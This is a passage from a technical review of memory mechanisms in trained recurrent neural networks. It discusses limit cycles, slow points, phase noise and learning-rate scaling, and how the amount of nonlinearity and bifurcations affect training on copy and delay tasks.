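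An oscillation during the delay is weak evidence that a cycle stores the memory. In *Storing Cycles in Hopfield-type Networks with Pseudoinverse Learning Rule* (2013), Zhang, Dangelmayr and Oprea built cyclic patterns directly into the weights of networks with delayed connections. Depending on the pattern, the network replayed it as a stable limit cycle, an unstable one, or a long transient oscillation. They cite earlier simulations of neuron rings whose oscillations lasted a long time, although theory predicted that they would eventually stop.

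### What noise does to a phase

Noise affects a memory stored in phase differently from one stored in amplitude. According to *Stable limit cycles perturbed by noise* (2015), a continuous-time system corrects small pushes away from a stable limit cycle but not pushes along it. Random pushes along the cycle therefore add up, and the phase wanders as in Brownian motion. *Small noise and long time phase diffusion in stochastic limit cycle oscillators* (Giacomin, Poquet and Shapira, 2015) proves this for weak noise. If the noise has size ε, the phase error over times of about 1/ε² is close to Brownian motion plus a steady drift, and over longer times the drift dominates. The state stays close to the cycle for times that grow exponentially with 1/ε².

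An attracting 100-cycle in a discrete-time network should eventually correct phase errors too, provided they are small enough that the state does not slip to a neighbouring point. But if the attraction is weak, the correction is too slow to help much over 200 steps. Suppose noise adds an independent error of standard deviation σ along the weakest direction at every step. With an exponent of zero, the accumulated error after 200 steps is 14.1σ. With an exponent of −0.002, it is still 11.7σ. At −0.02 the error would be just 5.0σ, but a difference between two sequences in that direction would also have shrunk to 2 per cent of its original size. Contraction shrinks errors and memories equally when they lie in the same direction, so a transient memory cannot have most of the correction that an attractor provides.

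Slow growth improves the signal-to-noise ratio a little, as it does in the ring of cells. If the dominant direction expands by a factor of 1.005 at every step, the ratio at the cue is about 1.5 times that of a neutral direction.

Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, extends an earlier result to a window of n steps. The earlier result is that, with noise at every step, a normal recurrent matrix keeps a fixed total of information about past inputs. Over 200 steps with a modulus of 1, each input gets an equal share of 0.5 per cent. The oldest input gets 1.1 per cent with a modulus of 1.005 and 0.07 per cent with 0.992. A non-normal matrix can give some input directions more than this total, but only by giving others less. Lee also proves that if applying the matrix or its inverse repeatedly never stretches a vector by more than a fixed factor,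 the information about each input falls in proportion to 1/n.

A network can reduce the damage by storing the memory in the directions that noise disturbs least. Ichikawa and Kaneko trained networks with noise of standard deviation 0.04 on every unit, and these stayed accurate even under stronger noise than was used in training. After a single random push, the disturbed state came no closer to its original path than in networks trained without noise. But the disturbed states spread over fewer dimensions, mainly along the path, where a shift changes the phase but not the amplitude. Storing the memory this way would be harder in the copy network, because 16 bits are likely to need several of its slow directions, including phases.

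Another solution is to correct the phase against an external oscillation. Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, gave their networks a reference oscillation and trained them to answer with an oscillation in step with it after one stimulus and out of step after the other. Because a single trial is too short to distinguish a transient from a stable cycle, they recorded the state once per period of the reference and checked whether it approached a fixed point. Trajectories from 16 starting states converged on two cycles, one for each stimulus, and the eigenvalues showed that both were stable. The reference kept the phase from drifting, but the memory held only one bit. The copy network receives no input during the blanks that could serve as a reference.

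The preprint of Ghazizadeh and Ching's *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) reports that limit-cycle networks tolerated stimulus noise with more than ten times the variance of the first stimulus. Networks that used separate fixed points failed with much less noise, because it pushed the state into the wrong basin. This test measures how well a network filters its input, but not whether its memory would survive noise during the delay.

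### Measurements that would decide

If the sequence is stored on the settled 100-cycle, delays of 300 and 400 steps should work as well as 200, because the state returns to the same point after every lap. If it is stored in the transient, accuracy should fall at the longer delays, because each extra 100 steps stretches the dominant direction by another factor of 1.65 and turns or shrinks the others by different amounts. Brenner and Koppe found that solutions trained with a fixed delay did not transfer to randomly varying delays, but this does not distinguish the two accounts, because a delay of 230 steps, for example, would also put a perfect cycle at the wrong phase.

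The experimenter should test the original readout and also train a new one at each delay. In Lee's linear networks, a readout fitted for one delay fell to chance at longer ones although the stored information was unchanged, and adjusting the readout for the intervening steps restored its accuracy. If the original readout fails at 300 steps and a new one succeeds, the hidden state still holds the sequence, but not as a fixed position on a 100-cycle. If the original readout succeeds at 300 and 400 steps, the memory could still be in a very slow transient whose rotations nearly repeat every 100 steps. Testing at delays of several thousand steps would reveal such a transient.

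Adding noise to every unit during the delay and plotting accuracy against delay length would distinguish an attracting cycle from a neutral orbit, as long as the delays are much longer than 200 steps. The accumulated error eventually levels off on an attracting cycle, at about 16σ for an exponent of −0.002, whereas on a neutral orbit it would reach 45σ after 2,000 steps.

To measure how much of the memory is in the phase alone, the experimenter could take the state at the cue, let the network run without the cue until it settles, and record which of the 100 points it occupies after a whole number of laps. A decoder given only this number can get at most 76 per cent of symbols right, and the experimenter would compare its accuracy with that of a decoder given the full state. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports a similar phase code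 in some networks. Each of the integers 0, 1 and 2 shifted the phase along a limit cycle by a nearly constant amount, regardless of when it arrived, and adding up the average shifts predicted the phase at the end of the trial. That task needs only a few distinguishable phases, so they fit on a single cycle.

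## When does training produce a cycle, and when slow points or separate stable states?

Brenner and Koppe analyzed one representative network that solved the copy task. Another training run, or a small change to the task, might have produced a different mechanism. Several groups have studied this by training many networks on the same memory task and sorting them by what they do when left to run. Most used smooth tanh units, so their results apply only in part to piecewise-linear networks.

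### Two ways to delay a response

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks. They began with a delayed-activation task, in which the network starts from a given state, must output 0 during a delay and must then output 1 for a short response window. It must switch without an input signal, so it cannot solve the task by holding one steady pattern of activity.

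These first networks had 100 tanh units and a weight matrix of rank two, so two numbers describe their autonomous dynamics and the flow of the state can be drawn in a plane. Each step lasted 5 ms, so a 75 ms delay lasted 15 steps.

Training produced two solutions. In one, the state moves slowly along a line of slow points, leaves it at about the time the delay ends, crosses the boundary where the output switches to 1, and settles at a fixed point. In the other, the state follows a limit cycle, and the output is 1 on one part of the loop. The two look alike during the trial: in both, the units peak one after another in a fixed order. After the trial, activity in the slow-point network becomes constant, while the cycle repeats the sequence for as long as the network runs.

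Which solution appeared depended on the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights during training. In one set of examples from Kurtkaya and colleagues, a rate of 0.001 produced slow points, 0.01 produced a limit cycle, and at 1 the network did not learn the task.

A single network can also move from slow points to a limit cycle during training, so the solution found can depend on when training stops. In a network trained with a delay of 150 ms and a learning rate of 0.01, the loss dropped sharply when a line of slow points formed. The line then bent into a curve, and by the time the loss stopped oscillating, a limit cycle had replaced it.

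### Why long delays favour cycles

To explain the role of the learning rate, Kurtkaya and colleagues reduced each solution to an equation with one trainable number, r. They measured time in units of the network's time constant, which was 10 ms in their experiments.

The slow-point model is

dx/dt = x² + r

with x starting at zero. For negative r it has two fixed points, which merge at r = 0 and vanish when r is positive. The place where they met remains slow, and dynamicists call it a ghost. The state passes it and shoots off to infinity at time π/(2√r), which is when the output switches on. A delay of T therefore needs r = π²/(4T²), or about 0.025 for T = 10.

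In the cycle model, the state goes around a circle r times per unit of time, and the output is on during the second half of each lap. The first half has to last as long as the delay T, so r = 1/(2T), or 0.05 for T = 10.

In both models, the loss is the fraction of the delay during which the output is wrongly on plus the fraction of the response window during which it is wrongly off. Plotted against r, the loss has a sharp V at the correct value. Its slope does not shrink as r approaches that value, so gradient descent keeps jumping back and forth across the minimum. If r falls too low, the output stays off for the entire trial. The loss is then 1 and its gradient is zero, so training stops.

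The largest safe learning rate is the one at which a single jump just reaches this plateau. For the ghost, the slope just above the minimum is 2T²/π². When the delay is much longer than the response window R, the plateau begins about π²R/(2T³) below the minimum. For the cycle, the slope is 2T and the distance R/(2T²). Dividing distance by slope gives the critical rates:

| | Delay much longer than response | Delay and response equal |
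|---|---|---|
| Slow point | π⁴R / (4T⁵) | 3π⁴ / (32T⁴) |
| Cycle | R / (4T³) | 1 / (24T²) |

Doubling the delay cuts the critical learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for a slow point, but only 4 to 8 for a cycle. The slow point's formula has the larger constant, so a slow point tolerates higher learning rates at short delays. When the delay and response are equally long, the two formulas give the same critical rate at T = 14.8, or 148 ms. At longer delays, a cycle can survive some learning rates that are too high for a slow point.

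The models predict how the learning-rate limits scale, but the absolute values don't transfer to full networks. For a 150 ms delay and a 50 ms response, the cycle formula gives a critical learning rate of about 0.0004, whereas the network that switched from slow points to a cycle was trained at 0.01.

The scaling depends on how the trainable parameter enters the model. The ghost's delay scales as 1/√r and the cycle's as 1/r, but the exponents would be the same if training adjusted √r directly in the ghost model. In a smooth network, though, a small change in a weight usually changes r proportionally, so 1/√r scaling is the natural case for the ghost.

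In a piecewise-linear network with fixed slopes, the time to pass a slow point grows with the logarithm of 1/bias. The slow one-unit network from the first section, with slopes of 0.99 and 1.01, takes about 139 steps to move from −0.1 to 0.1 when the bias is 0.001, 480 steps when it is 0.0001, and 923 when it is 0.00001. The margin for error in the bias therefore shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. Training could instead lengthen the delay by bringing the slopes closer to 1, but the exponents of 4 to 5 need not hold for an AL-RNN.

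### The large experiment

In their main experiment, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained networks without the rank restriction on a delayed cue-discrimination task. One of two cues appears for 30 ms, and after a delay the network has 50 ms to respond on that cue's output channel. They varied the delay and the learning rate, and sorted every trained network into one of three groups.

A network counted as not learned if its accuracy was too low at the end of training or collapsed for more than 300 epochs after a good start. For the rest, the researchers let the network run on after the trial and measured how much the firing rates varied over a stretch as long as the trial. They classified the network as a limit cycle if the standard deviation was 0.1 or more, and as a slow point otherwise. This rule is quick enough to apply to tens of thousands of networks, but a slowly decaying oscillation or a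 quasi-periodic orbit would also count as a cycle.

At short delays and low learning rates the networks had slow points, at longer delays they had cycles, and beyond a certain delay they learned nothing. That maximum delay depended on the learning rate. In the February 2025 preprint, the critical learning rate, above which the networks learned nothing, was inversely proportional to the delay raised to the power 2.40. This exponent is within the range of 2 to 3 predicted for cycles, and it means that a delay ten times as long needs a learning rate about 250 times smaller.

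The fit is to the border between learning and failure, and at long delays the networks nearest that border mostly used cycles. It therefore supports the cycle model but provides little evidence about the steeper exponents predicted for slow points. A fit to the border between slow points and cycles would test those exponents.

A control with 8,000 more networks removed the delay. The networks had to respond from the moment the cue appeared, and the length of the response window hardly affected whether they learned. The difficulty therefore comes from having to withhold the response, not from long trials alone.

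### What a few milliseconds of silence change

The original task does not constrain the network after its response. Kurtkaya and colleagues added a post-reaction period in which the output had to return to 0. In the rank-two networks, with a delay of 30 ms and a response of 10 ms, a 30 ms post-reaction period was enough to change most solutions from stable fixed points to limit cycles. In the large experiment, the networks that learned the modified task had cycles at all delays.

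This is probably because a slow-point network can end the original task by coming to rest with its output on. To switch the output off again at the right time, it would need a second timed passage, whereas a cycle switches the output on and off in one lap.

The shift toward cycles is better supported than the prediction that long delays are easier to learn with the added silence. That prediction comes from the preprint's exponent of 1.57 for the modified task, which implies that doubling the delay would cut the critical learning rate by a factor of 3, compared with 5.3 in the original task. But 1.57 lies outside the range of either model, and in the group's later analysis both exponents were close to 2.7.

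Experimenters who train animals often make such choices, for instance whether a mouse must wait after licking a spout. If they compare the animal's brain with a network trained on a slightly different version of the task, the two may use different mechanisms simply because the tasks differed.

### Copying after an unpredictable delay

In another variant of the copy task, Brenner and Koppe let the cue arrive after a random interval. Solutions found with a fixed delay did not transfer, and the networks had to learn a different strategy. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few PWL units and peaked at an intermediate number.

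The successful networks still spent the whole delay in one linear region. During recall they crossed several, whereas the fixed-delay network with one ReLU had stayed in one. A decoder given only the sequence of bitcodes during recall identified about 60 per cent of the symbols, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the bitcodes carry at least 0.4 of the 2 bits in each symbol. The rest may be in the continuous values of the units, or a better decoder might find more of it in the bitcodes.

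The four rings of eight cells from the discussion of linear memory show why an unpredictable cue would require nonlinearity at recall. After a delay of unknown length, the first symbol could be in any of the eight cells. Suppose a fifth ring carries a single 1 that moves in step with the first symbol, marking its cell throughout the delay. Storage remains linear, but to answer, the network must multiply marker by symbol to pick out the symbol in the marked cell, and a linear readout cannot do that. A ReLU can, because max(0, m + s − 1) is 1 only when the marker m and the symbol s are both 1. Different ReLUs would then switch on for different symbols, so the answer could be read from the bitcodes.

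In this design the bitcodes would identify every symbol, so the trained networks must be using a less tidy solution. Brenner and Koppe list a limit cycle as the motif here, as they do for the fixed delay. If the memory circulates, the same sequence reaches the cue in a different phase on each trial, and the network needs something like the marker to decode it. The network could also avoid this problem by holding its state nearly still. The eigenvalues of the region used during the delay would distinguish the two cases, since a stationary memory needs eigenvalues near 1 and a circulating one needs complex pairs with sizeable angles.

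### Four mechanisms for one task

Kurtkaya and colleagues compared two mechanisms. Ghazizadeh and Ching, whose limit-cycle networks appeared in the previous section, found four mechanisms in 1,524 tanh networks trained on a single task. The network sees two noisy stimuli, each representing a handwritten 0 or 1 and lasting 100 steps, with a 50-step delay after each. It then reports the sum of the two digits.

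They sorted the networks by stopping each trial at the end of the delay, letting the network run without input for ten times the length of a trial, and looking at where its state ended up.

| Mechanism | Networks | Where the state goes without input | Much longer delay | Noise on the first stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | stays where it is | memory survives | fails at modest noise |
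| Indirect fixed point | 534 | to a fixed point that does not encode the stimulus | memory fades after about twice the trained delay | tolerates it |
| Limit cycle | 182 | to a stable cycle | memory fades | tolerates it |
| Mixed | 105 | to a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the stimulus | memory fades | tolerates it |

In the direct networks, each memory has its own fixed point. One example had four fixed points in total, covering both memories and answers. The indirect networks store the stimulus in the slow directions along which the state approaches a single fixed point, and units that peak at neighbouring times are more strongly connected to each other, much as in a chain. Ghazizadeh and Ching think the limit-cycle networks also store the memory in slow directions, which the cycle's presence creates, rather than in the cycle itself.

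Noise makes the direct networks fail by pushing them into the wrong basin. A basin corrects a small disturbance that comes after the stimulus, but noise on the stimulus itself adds up over 100 steps. A network with only one attractor cannot fail this way.

The starting weights strongly influenced the outcome. The training method changes only the readout weights, but fixed random weights feed the readout back into the network. When these feedback weights had a large variance, training tended to produce direct fixed points. As the variance fell, only indirect fixed points and limit cycles remained. Four example networks had the same random seed and overall connection strength, but their feedback variances were 1 for the direct network, 0.2 for the limit cycle, 0.1 for the mixed one and 0.05 for the indirect one. The sparsity of the initial connections made no significant difference.

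The relative counts in the table therefore depend partly on which settings the researchers tried. The training signal also matters because, during each delay, it pushed a linear projection of the activity toward a constant value, which favors a steady memory. When Ghazizadeh and Ching used the standard version of the method, which does not restrict the error to the delays and the response, the indirect mechanism did not appear.

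### Small weights, low activity or resistance to noise

Those studies record which mechanisms training finds. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, asked which mechanism is best for a given objective. Their simplest network is linear. It receives a number as a brief pulse and must output the same number after a delay τ. Many weight matrices can do this, and Qian and Pehlevan chose among them by minimizing the total squared activity plus λ times the squared size of the weights.

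When λ is large, small weights matter most, and the best solution is the simplest form of slow mode, a single persistent direction. The input writes the number into this direction, self-excitation almost exactly offsets the leak, and the readout reads from the same direction. When λ is small, low activity matters most, and the best networks pass the number through many directions in turn, then amplify it just before the readout needs it. A chain of N units can reduce the total activity to roughly πτ/N, close to the theoretical minimum of τ/N. Between these extremes, the estimated best chain length scales as τ^(3/4)/λ^(1/4), so reducing λ by a factor of 16 doubles it.

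Low activity costs robustness, and for a linear network the trade-off has a short proof. Let x(t) be the state at time t after an input of 1, and let q(t) be the list of how much a small push to each unit at time t would change the final output. Because the network is linear, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the output, which is 1, at every moment of the delay. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

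(sum of |x|² over time) × (sum of |q|² over time) ≥ τ²

The variance that noise adds to the output is proportional to the second sum. For a network at this limit, halving the activity doubles the noise variance. This is consistent with the earlier theoretical result that an amplifying chain stores the most information in the presence of noise, because that result concerned the signal-to-noise ratio and did not penalize activity.

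Qian and Pehlevan then trained tanh networks to remember whether a stimulus was +1 or −1. With a strong penalty on weights, the networks stored the two values as two stable fixed points. Below a critical value of λ, these fixed points disappeared and the state followed a transient path, with activity concentrated in the response window. The low-activity networks were again more sensitive to noise.

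For a comparison with the brain, they trained networks to reproduce one projection of activity recorded in the premotor cortex of mice that had to remember a cue until a "go" signal. On test trials where the signal came late or never, only networks trained with noise kept the choice. In the networks with lower activity, pushes along directions of low variance, which PCA ranks last, flipped the choice more often.

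More than one design can keep each of these quantities low. Qian and Pehlevan also construct a network with high-dimensional oscillations whose activity is within a constant factor of the minimum, so a chain is not the only low-activity solution.

### Cycles that do hold the memory

The networks of Pals, Macke and Barak follow a reference oscillation and store each stimulus in its own limit cycle. While a stimulus is on, the other stimulus's cycle becomes unstable and disappears, so the state moves to the cycle for the current stimulus. Pals and colleagues extended this to four stimuli with four cycles.

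It works only for certain combinations, or "islands", of the reference signal's frequency and amplitude, where both cycles stayed stable. At low frequencies, they did so only if the amplitude was also low.

The same training task also produced a second solution, in which units encode the stimulus in their average activity, with the oscillation superimposed. In a rank-one network, Pals and colleagues found three stable fixed points underlying this solution. They trained six networks for each combination of several settings to see what determined which solution emerged. Rank-one networks learned only the average-activity code, since they cannot oscillate on their own. At rank two or higher, a linear readout with a penalty on average activity generally led to the phase code, while a tanh readout without the penalty generally led to the average-activity code. If the starting weights already produced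 oscillations, the phase code became more likely, and every rank-two network learned it.

Some of these phase codes appeared because the researchers' penalty directly discourages networks from storing anything in average activity. Such a penalty is legitimate for studying phase codes, but the results are weak evidence of how often networks would learn them without it. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic*, too, only some of the trained networks learned a phase code.

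Earlier training can have a similar effect. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* (2025) compares networks with the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Some of the networks went through a "shaping" stage before the full task, and limit cycles were prominent only in those networks. Turning the cue on pulled the activity away from the cycle toward a fixed point.

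### Testing beyond the trial

A network's answers, and even its activity during a trial, are therefore a poor guide to its mechanism. Kurtkaya and colleagues describe their slow points and cycles as equivalent within the task window. The difference may never show in an animal, because connections between neurons can change quickly after the trial. An artificial network's weights stay fixed, so an experimenter can look for the difference by running the network past the end of the trial.

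For the copy network, this means running it past the recall phase as well as through a longer delay. Brenner and Koppe did this kind of test when they ran the network without input and found the 100-cycle. The test can separate mechanisms that look alike within the trial, but a network can end on a cycle without storing its memory there, as Ghazizadeh and Ching's forgetful limit-cycle networks do.

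The second test is to repeat the analysis across training runs. If only one network is analysed and it settles into a cycle, the share of all such networks that do so could be as low as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If ten out of ten did, the share would be at least 74 per cent at the same confidence level. Brenner and Koppe trained ten networks on the copy task for each number of piecewise-linear units. Analysing all the successful ones with a single ReLU would take little extra work, because each has only two regions to solve.

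Brenner and Koppe's networks are not trained to produce any particular output after the last recalled symbol. The experiments with tanh networks suggest training some of them to stay silent for a period after that symbol, at several learning rates and delays, and counting the cycles. If the AL-RNN behaves like the networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues, cycles should be more common when silence is required and when delays are longer. If the counts hardly change, the 100-cycle probably comes more from the architecture, or from the penalty that pulls half the self-connections toward 1, than from the task.

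## Why does a little nonlinearity help these networks learn, and a lot hurt?

The network that settled into a 100-cycle had a single ReLU. A network with fifty ReLUs could compute the same thing, because a ReLU unit whose value stays positive behaves like a linear unit. But under the same training, networks with fifty ReLUs recalled fewer symbols than networks with none.

### The sweep over nonlinear units

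Brenner and Koppe trained 50-unit networks on the fixed-delay copy task and varied the number of nonlinear units. They tried ReLU, GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), tanh, and hardtanh (a piecewise-linear approximation of tanh). The table shows the average percentage of symbols recalled and the spread between training runs.

| Nonlinear function | 3 of 50 units | All 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92 ± 3 | 39 ± 5 |
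| GELU | 96 ± 3 | 38 ± 6 |
| tanh | 90 ± 3 | 58 ± 6 |
| hardtanh | 88 ± 6 | 46 ± 4 |

Purely linear networks recalled 58 ± 3 per cent of the symbols, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Adding one ReLU was often enough for perfect recall. The best run with three ReLUs recalled every symbol, while the best with fifty recalled 48 per cent, so the gap is probably not due to unlucky starting weights.

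Two gated networks also did poorly. The LSTM got 54 ± 12 per cent, and its simpler relative, the GRU (gated recurrent unit), got 69 ± 7. These figures probably reflect the training as much as the architectures. Brenner and Koppe used one learning rate and one penalty strength throughout, without fine tuning, to isolate the effect of nonlinearity. They had 1,000 training sequences and held out a tenth of them to choose the best model. Park and colleagues gave their networks 10,000 sequences and 200 rounds of tuning on a harder copy task, with ten symbols from an alphabet of eight. An ordinary GRU then reached a loss of 0.22 after 2,000 blank steps, compared with about 2.08 for guessing.

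More data or a lower learning rate might also help the fully nonlinear networks. When Brenner and Koppe trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks at once, sparsely nonlinear networks did best with 20 examples per task, but fully nonlinear ones did best with 500. The sweep therefore shows that a few ReLUs make the copy task easier to learn from little data with standard training settings, but networks with fifty ReLUs may still be able to learn it.

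The benefit carries over only partly to other architectures. A linear transformer, whose attention takes less compute than the standard form, scored over 95 per cent on the copy task with nonlinearity in the last layer alone, and lower with nonlinearity in every layer. The fully linear, sparse and standard versions of S4, which stacks linear recurrent layers, all came close to perfect recall.

### How many linear regions the networks use

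During recall, the best network with three ReLUs stayed in a few linear regions, while the best with fifty spread its activity over hundreds. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since three ReLUs allow only eight regions. The networks with ten ReLUs are better evidence, because they had 1,024 regions available and still spent most of recall in a small subset of them.

Among networks with fifty ReLUs trained to add two marked numbers, the best one switched between few regions and the worst between many. But switching between many regions could be a result of failed training rather than its cause.

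On the same task, training fully nonlinear networks often pushed a unit's average activity so far from zero that the unit never switched, which in effect made it linear again. Brenner and Koppe argue that learning this is harder than starting with linear units. Training and test errors were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.995), so overfitting does not explain why some of these networks did badly.

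Fewer ReLUs were not always better. Many networks with one ReLU never found the solution to the addition task. The most accurate single network was fully nonlinear, although the typical fully nonlinear network was less accurate than one with a few ReLUs. On both tasks, extra ReLUs seem to hurt by making training less likely to find a good solution.

### Gradients through 200 Jacobians

To adjust a weight, training needs the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. A recurrent network uses the same weight at every step, so its gradient is a sum with one contribution per step. The contribution from step t to an error at step T contains the product

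J_T J_{T−1} … J_{t+1}

of all the Jacobians in between. In the copy task, the gradient that links the storing of a symbol to its recall must pass through about 200 of them. If each shrinks it by 5 per cent, 0.004 per cent remains. If each stretches it by 5 per cent, it grows 17,000-fold. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

The same product determines how the state itself evolves, so memory and learning are closely linked. *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies* (Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues, 2019) uses this link to prove that if a piecewise-linear network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, and every Jacobian there shrinks all vectors, its gradients stay bounded however long the sequence. They can still be too small to learn from.

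ReLUs complicate the product of Jacobians because each switch replaces one column of a Jacobian. A copy trial lasts about 217 steps, so a network with fifty ReLUs has nearly 11,000 signs that could flip, while a network with three has about 650. The gradient is correct only for the current sequence of bitcodes, so a weight update that changes this sequence can have effects the gradient did not include. Such updates are probably more common in networks with more ReLUs.

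### Bifurcations and jumps in the loss

A bifurcation is a sudden change in a network's set of fixed points or cycles, or in their stability, as a weight changes smoothly. The one-unit network of Monfared and Durstewitz shows how a bifurcation can make the loss jump. Its stable 3-cycle vanishes when the slope d on the positive side rises too far. Suppose the network must repeat a pattern of three values. At d = −4 it also has an unstable 3-cycle, whose third point lies across the border from the stable cycle's third point.

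As training raises d, the third points of the two cycles approach the border from opposite sides. At d = −3.5 they meet there and both cycles vanish. Just above that value, the motion is chaotic. A state that starts near where the cycles were soon leaves, because its distance from them grows about fivefold per lap. Raising d from −3.51 to −3.49 is therefore enough to make a regular output irregular.

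Eisenmann and colleagues trace the idea that bifurcations disrupt training to Doya's 1992 work on networks with a single smooth unit. They proved that in piecewise-linear networks, the loss gradient goes to zero when a stable fixed point or cycle collides with a border, as in the example. The gradient goes to infinity at a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, where a fixed point or a point of a cycle moves off to infinity as an eigenvalue approaches 1.

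Simple cases suggest that the first result does not hold for every parameter. For example, a unit with slopes of 0.5 and −1.5 and a negative bias h has a stable fixed point at 2h. When h rises to zero, the fixed point reaches the border, and a 2-cycle then replaces it. The fixed point's sensitivity to the slope of 0.5 is 4h, which vanishes at the border, but its sensitivity to the bias stays at 2.

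The second result applies to long runs. For a linear unit with a bias of 0.001, raising the self-connection from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the fixed point's sensitivity to the self-connection from 1,000 to 100,000. But if the unit starts at zero and runs for only 200 steps, the sensitivity of its state stays below 20 as the self-connection approaches 1, because the state has too little time to move far.

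Eisenmann and colleagues also looked for these effects in training. They trained a network to reproduce a 16-cycle while letting only two parameters change, and used SCYFI to map the bifurcations. Steep cliffs in the loss lay along the bifurcation curves, and the loss jumped whenever training crossed one. In their 272-parameter cortical-neuron network, a degenerate transcritical bifurcation sent the state to minus infinity, and the network lost the spiking it had learned. Earlier results are mixed. Their review cites one study that found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, and another that found large gradients at bifurcation boundaries.

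Brenner and Koppe saw a similar contrast in their loss curves. On the copy task, linear networks trained smoothly but stopped at a high loss. With one or five ReLUs, some runs reached a low loss with only occasional jumps. With fifty, the loss jumped often and the gradients stayed large throughout. They interpret the jumps as bifurcations. Running SCYFI on the weights saved before and after each jump would test this.

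One remedy is generalized teacher forcing, which replaces part of the network's state at each training step with a state inferred from the data. If the norms of A and W sum to r > 1, and the inferred state makes up a share α > 1 − 1/r of the new state, degenerate transcritical bifurcations cannot occur. For r = 1.25 the threshold is 20 per cent. In a test on a two-dimensional cycle, the method smoothed a jagged loss curve. But the copy task provides no data about the hidden state during the blanks, and pulling the state toward the same values on every trial would erase the memory.

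A network trained on the copy task must go through at least one bifurcation during training to end with a 100-cycle. Brenner and Koppe drew the starting weights in W from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 50 units, the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix has a modulus of about 0.07, so the untrained network should quickly settle to a single fixed point.

### Cycles that keep gradients alive

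Park and colleagues asked which kinds of dynamics keep gradients usable over arbitrarily long delays. Their theory covers continuous time and weak inputs. Over long intervals, gradients carried backward through time grow or shrink at the same exponential rates as small perturbations carried forward. These rates are the Lyapunov exponents. Gradients vanish along directions with negative exponents and explode along those with positive ones, so they stay usable only along directions with zero exponents.

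The network with two stable fixed points, which can store one bit forever, therefore has vanishing gradients. Continuous attractors, which are lines or rings of resting states, avoid this problem because a push along the line or ring persists. But almost any small change in the weights destroys them, and training changes the weights constantly. For example, a network that starts with a continuous attractor, with all its weights at zero, loses it once gradient-based training begins. The original LSTM kept its line attractors by giving them no trainable parameters.

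A stable limit cycle also has one zero Lyapunov exponent. Unlike a continuous attractor, it survives small changes in the weights, which only slightly alter its shape and period. Several independent cycles, whose combined motion can be quasi-periodic, give one zero exponent each. Park and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors are the only dynamics that keep gradients from vanishing and also survive small parameter changes in general.

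The argument is strongest for a single cycle in continuous time. Park and colleagues note that if training couples several cycles until they synchronize, only one zero exponent remains. In discrete time, a small weight change can lock a quasi-periodic orbit into an exact k-cycle, whose exponents are all negative. Neither problem necessarily matters over 200 steps, because a slightly negative exponent weakens the gradient only a little.

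A gradient that persists can also point the wrong way. On a cycle, the gradient varies with the phase, so Park and colleagues predict that learning could increase the error at some delays. A push along a 100-cycle returns to its original orientation after 200 steps. This may have made that period easier to learn in Brenner and Koppe's network, but one network is not enough evidence to be sure.

To test the theory, Park and colleagues started training from networks that already oscillated. They divided the recurrent weights into 2 × 2 blocks, each a rotation multiplied by a gain, and chose angles and gains that make each pair of units oscillate on its own. Training could then change every weight. The networks had 250 units, and the table gives the average loss of five trained models on the ten-symbol copy task.

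| Network and starting weights | 100 blanks | 2,000 blanks | 100 to 120 blanks, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, default | 1.86 | 1.99 | 1.85 |
| tanh, orthogonal | 1.35 | 1.98 | 1.55 |
| tanh, oscillating | 0.00016 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| GRU, default | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| GRU, oscillating | 0.00013 | 0.35 | 0.00000015 |
| LSTM | 1.18 | 1.61 | 1.57 |

Starting with oscillations helped the tanh networks at every delay. It helped the GRU at short delays, but at 2,000 blanks the default GRU did better. One competing design, the LipschitzRNN, reached 0.03 at 100 blanks and 0.02 with the random delay, although Park and colleagues write that only their networks learned the copy task reliably. After training, many of the networks that had started with oscillations no longer had them, so cycles can help training find a solution without being part of that solution.

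### Pulling half the units toward memory

Brenner and Koppe's networks did not start with oscillations, but they had another aid, which Schmidt and colleagues call manifold-attractor regularization. It adds a penalty to the loss:

τ [ Σ (Aᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σ Wᵢⱼ² + Σ hᵢ² ]

The sums cover only a chosen group of units i, and the middle sum covers all their incoming connections from other units j. With a large τ, each of these units would keep its value forever unless an input changed it, and the group would form a continuous attractor. With a moderate τ, the attractor is only approximate, so the units forget slowly. The other units can still be used for computation. Schmidt and colleagues preferred this to forcing the whole weight matrix to be orthogonal, which would rule out chaos and multiple attractors.

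Brenner and Koppe applied the penalty to half the units with τ = 0.1. If the starting weights shrink a signal to 7 per cent of its size at each step, almost nothing is left after 200 steps, so at first the recall errors provide no usable gradient for storing symbols. The penalty could matter because its gradient does not pass through time, so it can still raise the self-connections. At their learning rate of 0.001, this would take roughly 1,000 updates.

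The penalty favors units that hold still, but it is small for memories that circulate slowly. A pair of units that rotates by 3.6 degrees per step, completing a cycle every 100 steps, needs self-connections of 0.998 and cross-connections of plus and minus 0.063. Its penalty at τ = 0.1 is 0.0008. A pair that completes a cycle every eight steps, as in the ring of cells, has a penalty of 0.12, about 150 times as much. This difference may be one reason why the copy network learned such a long period.

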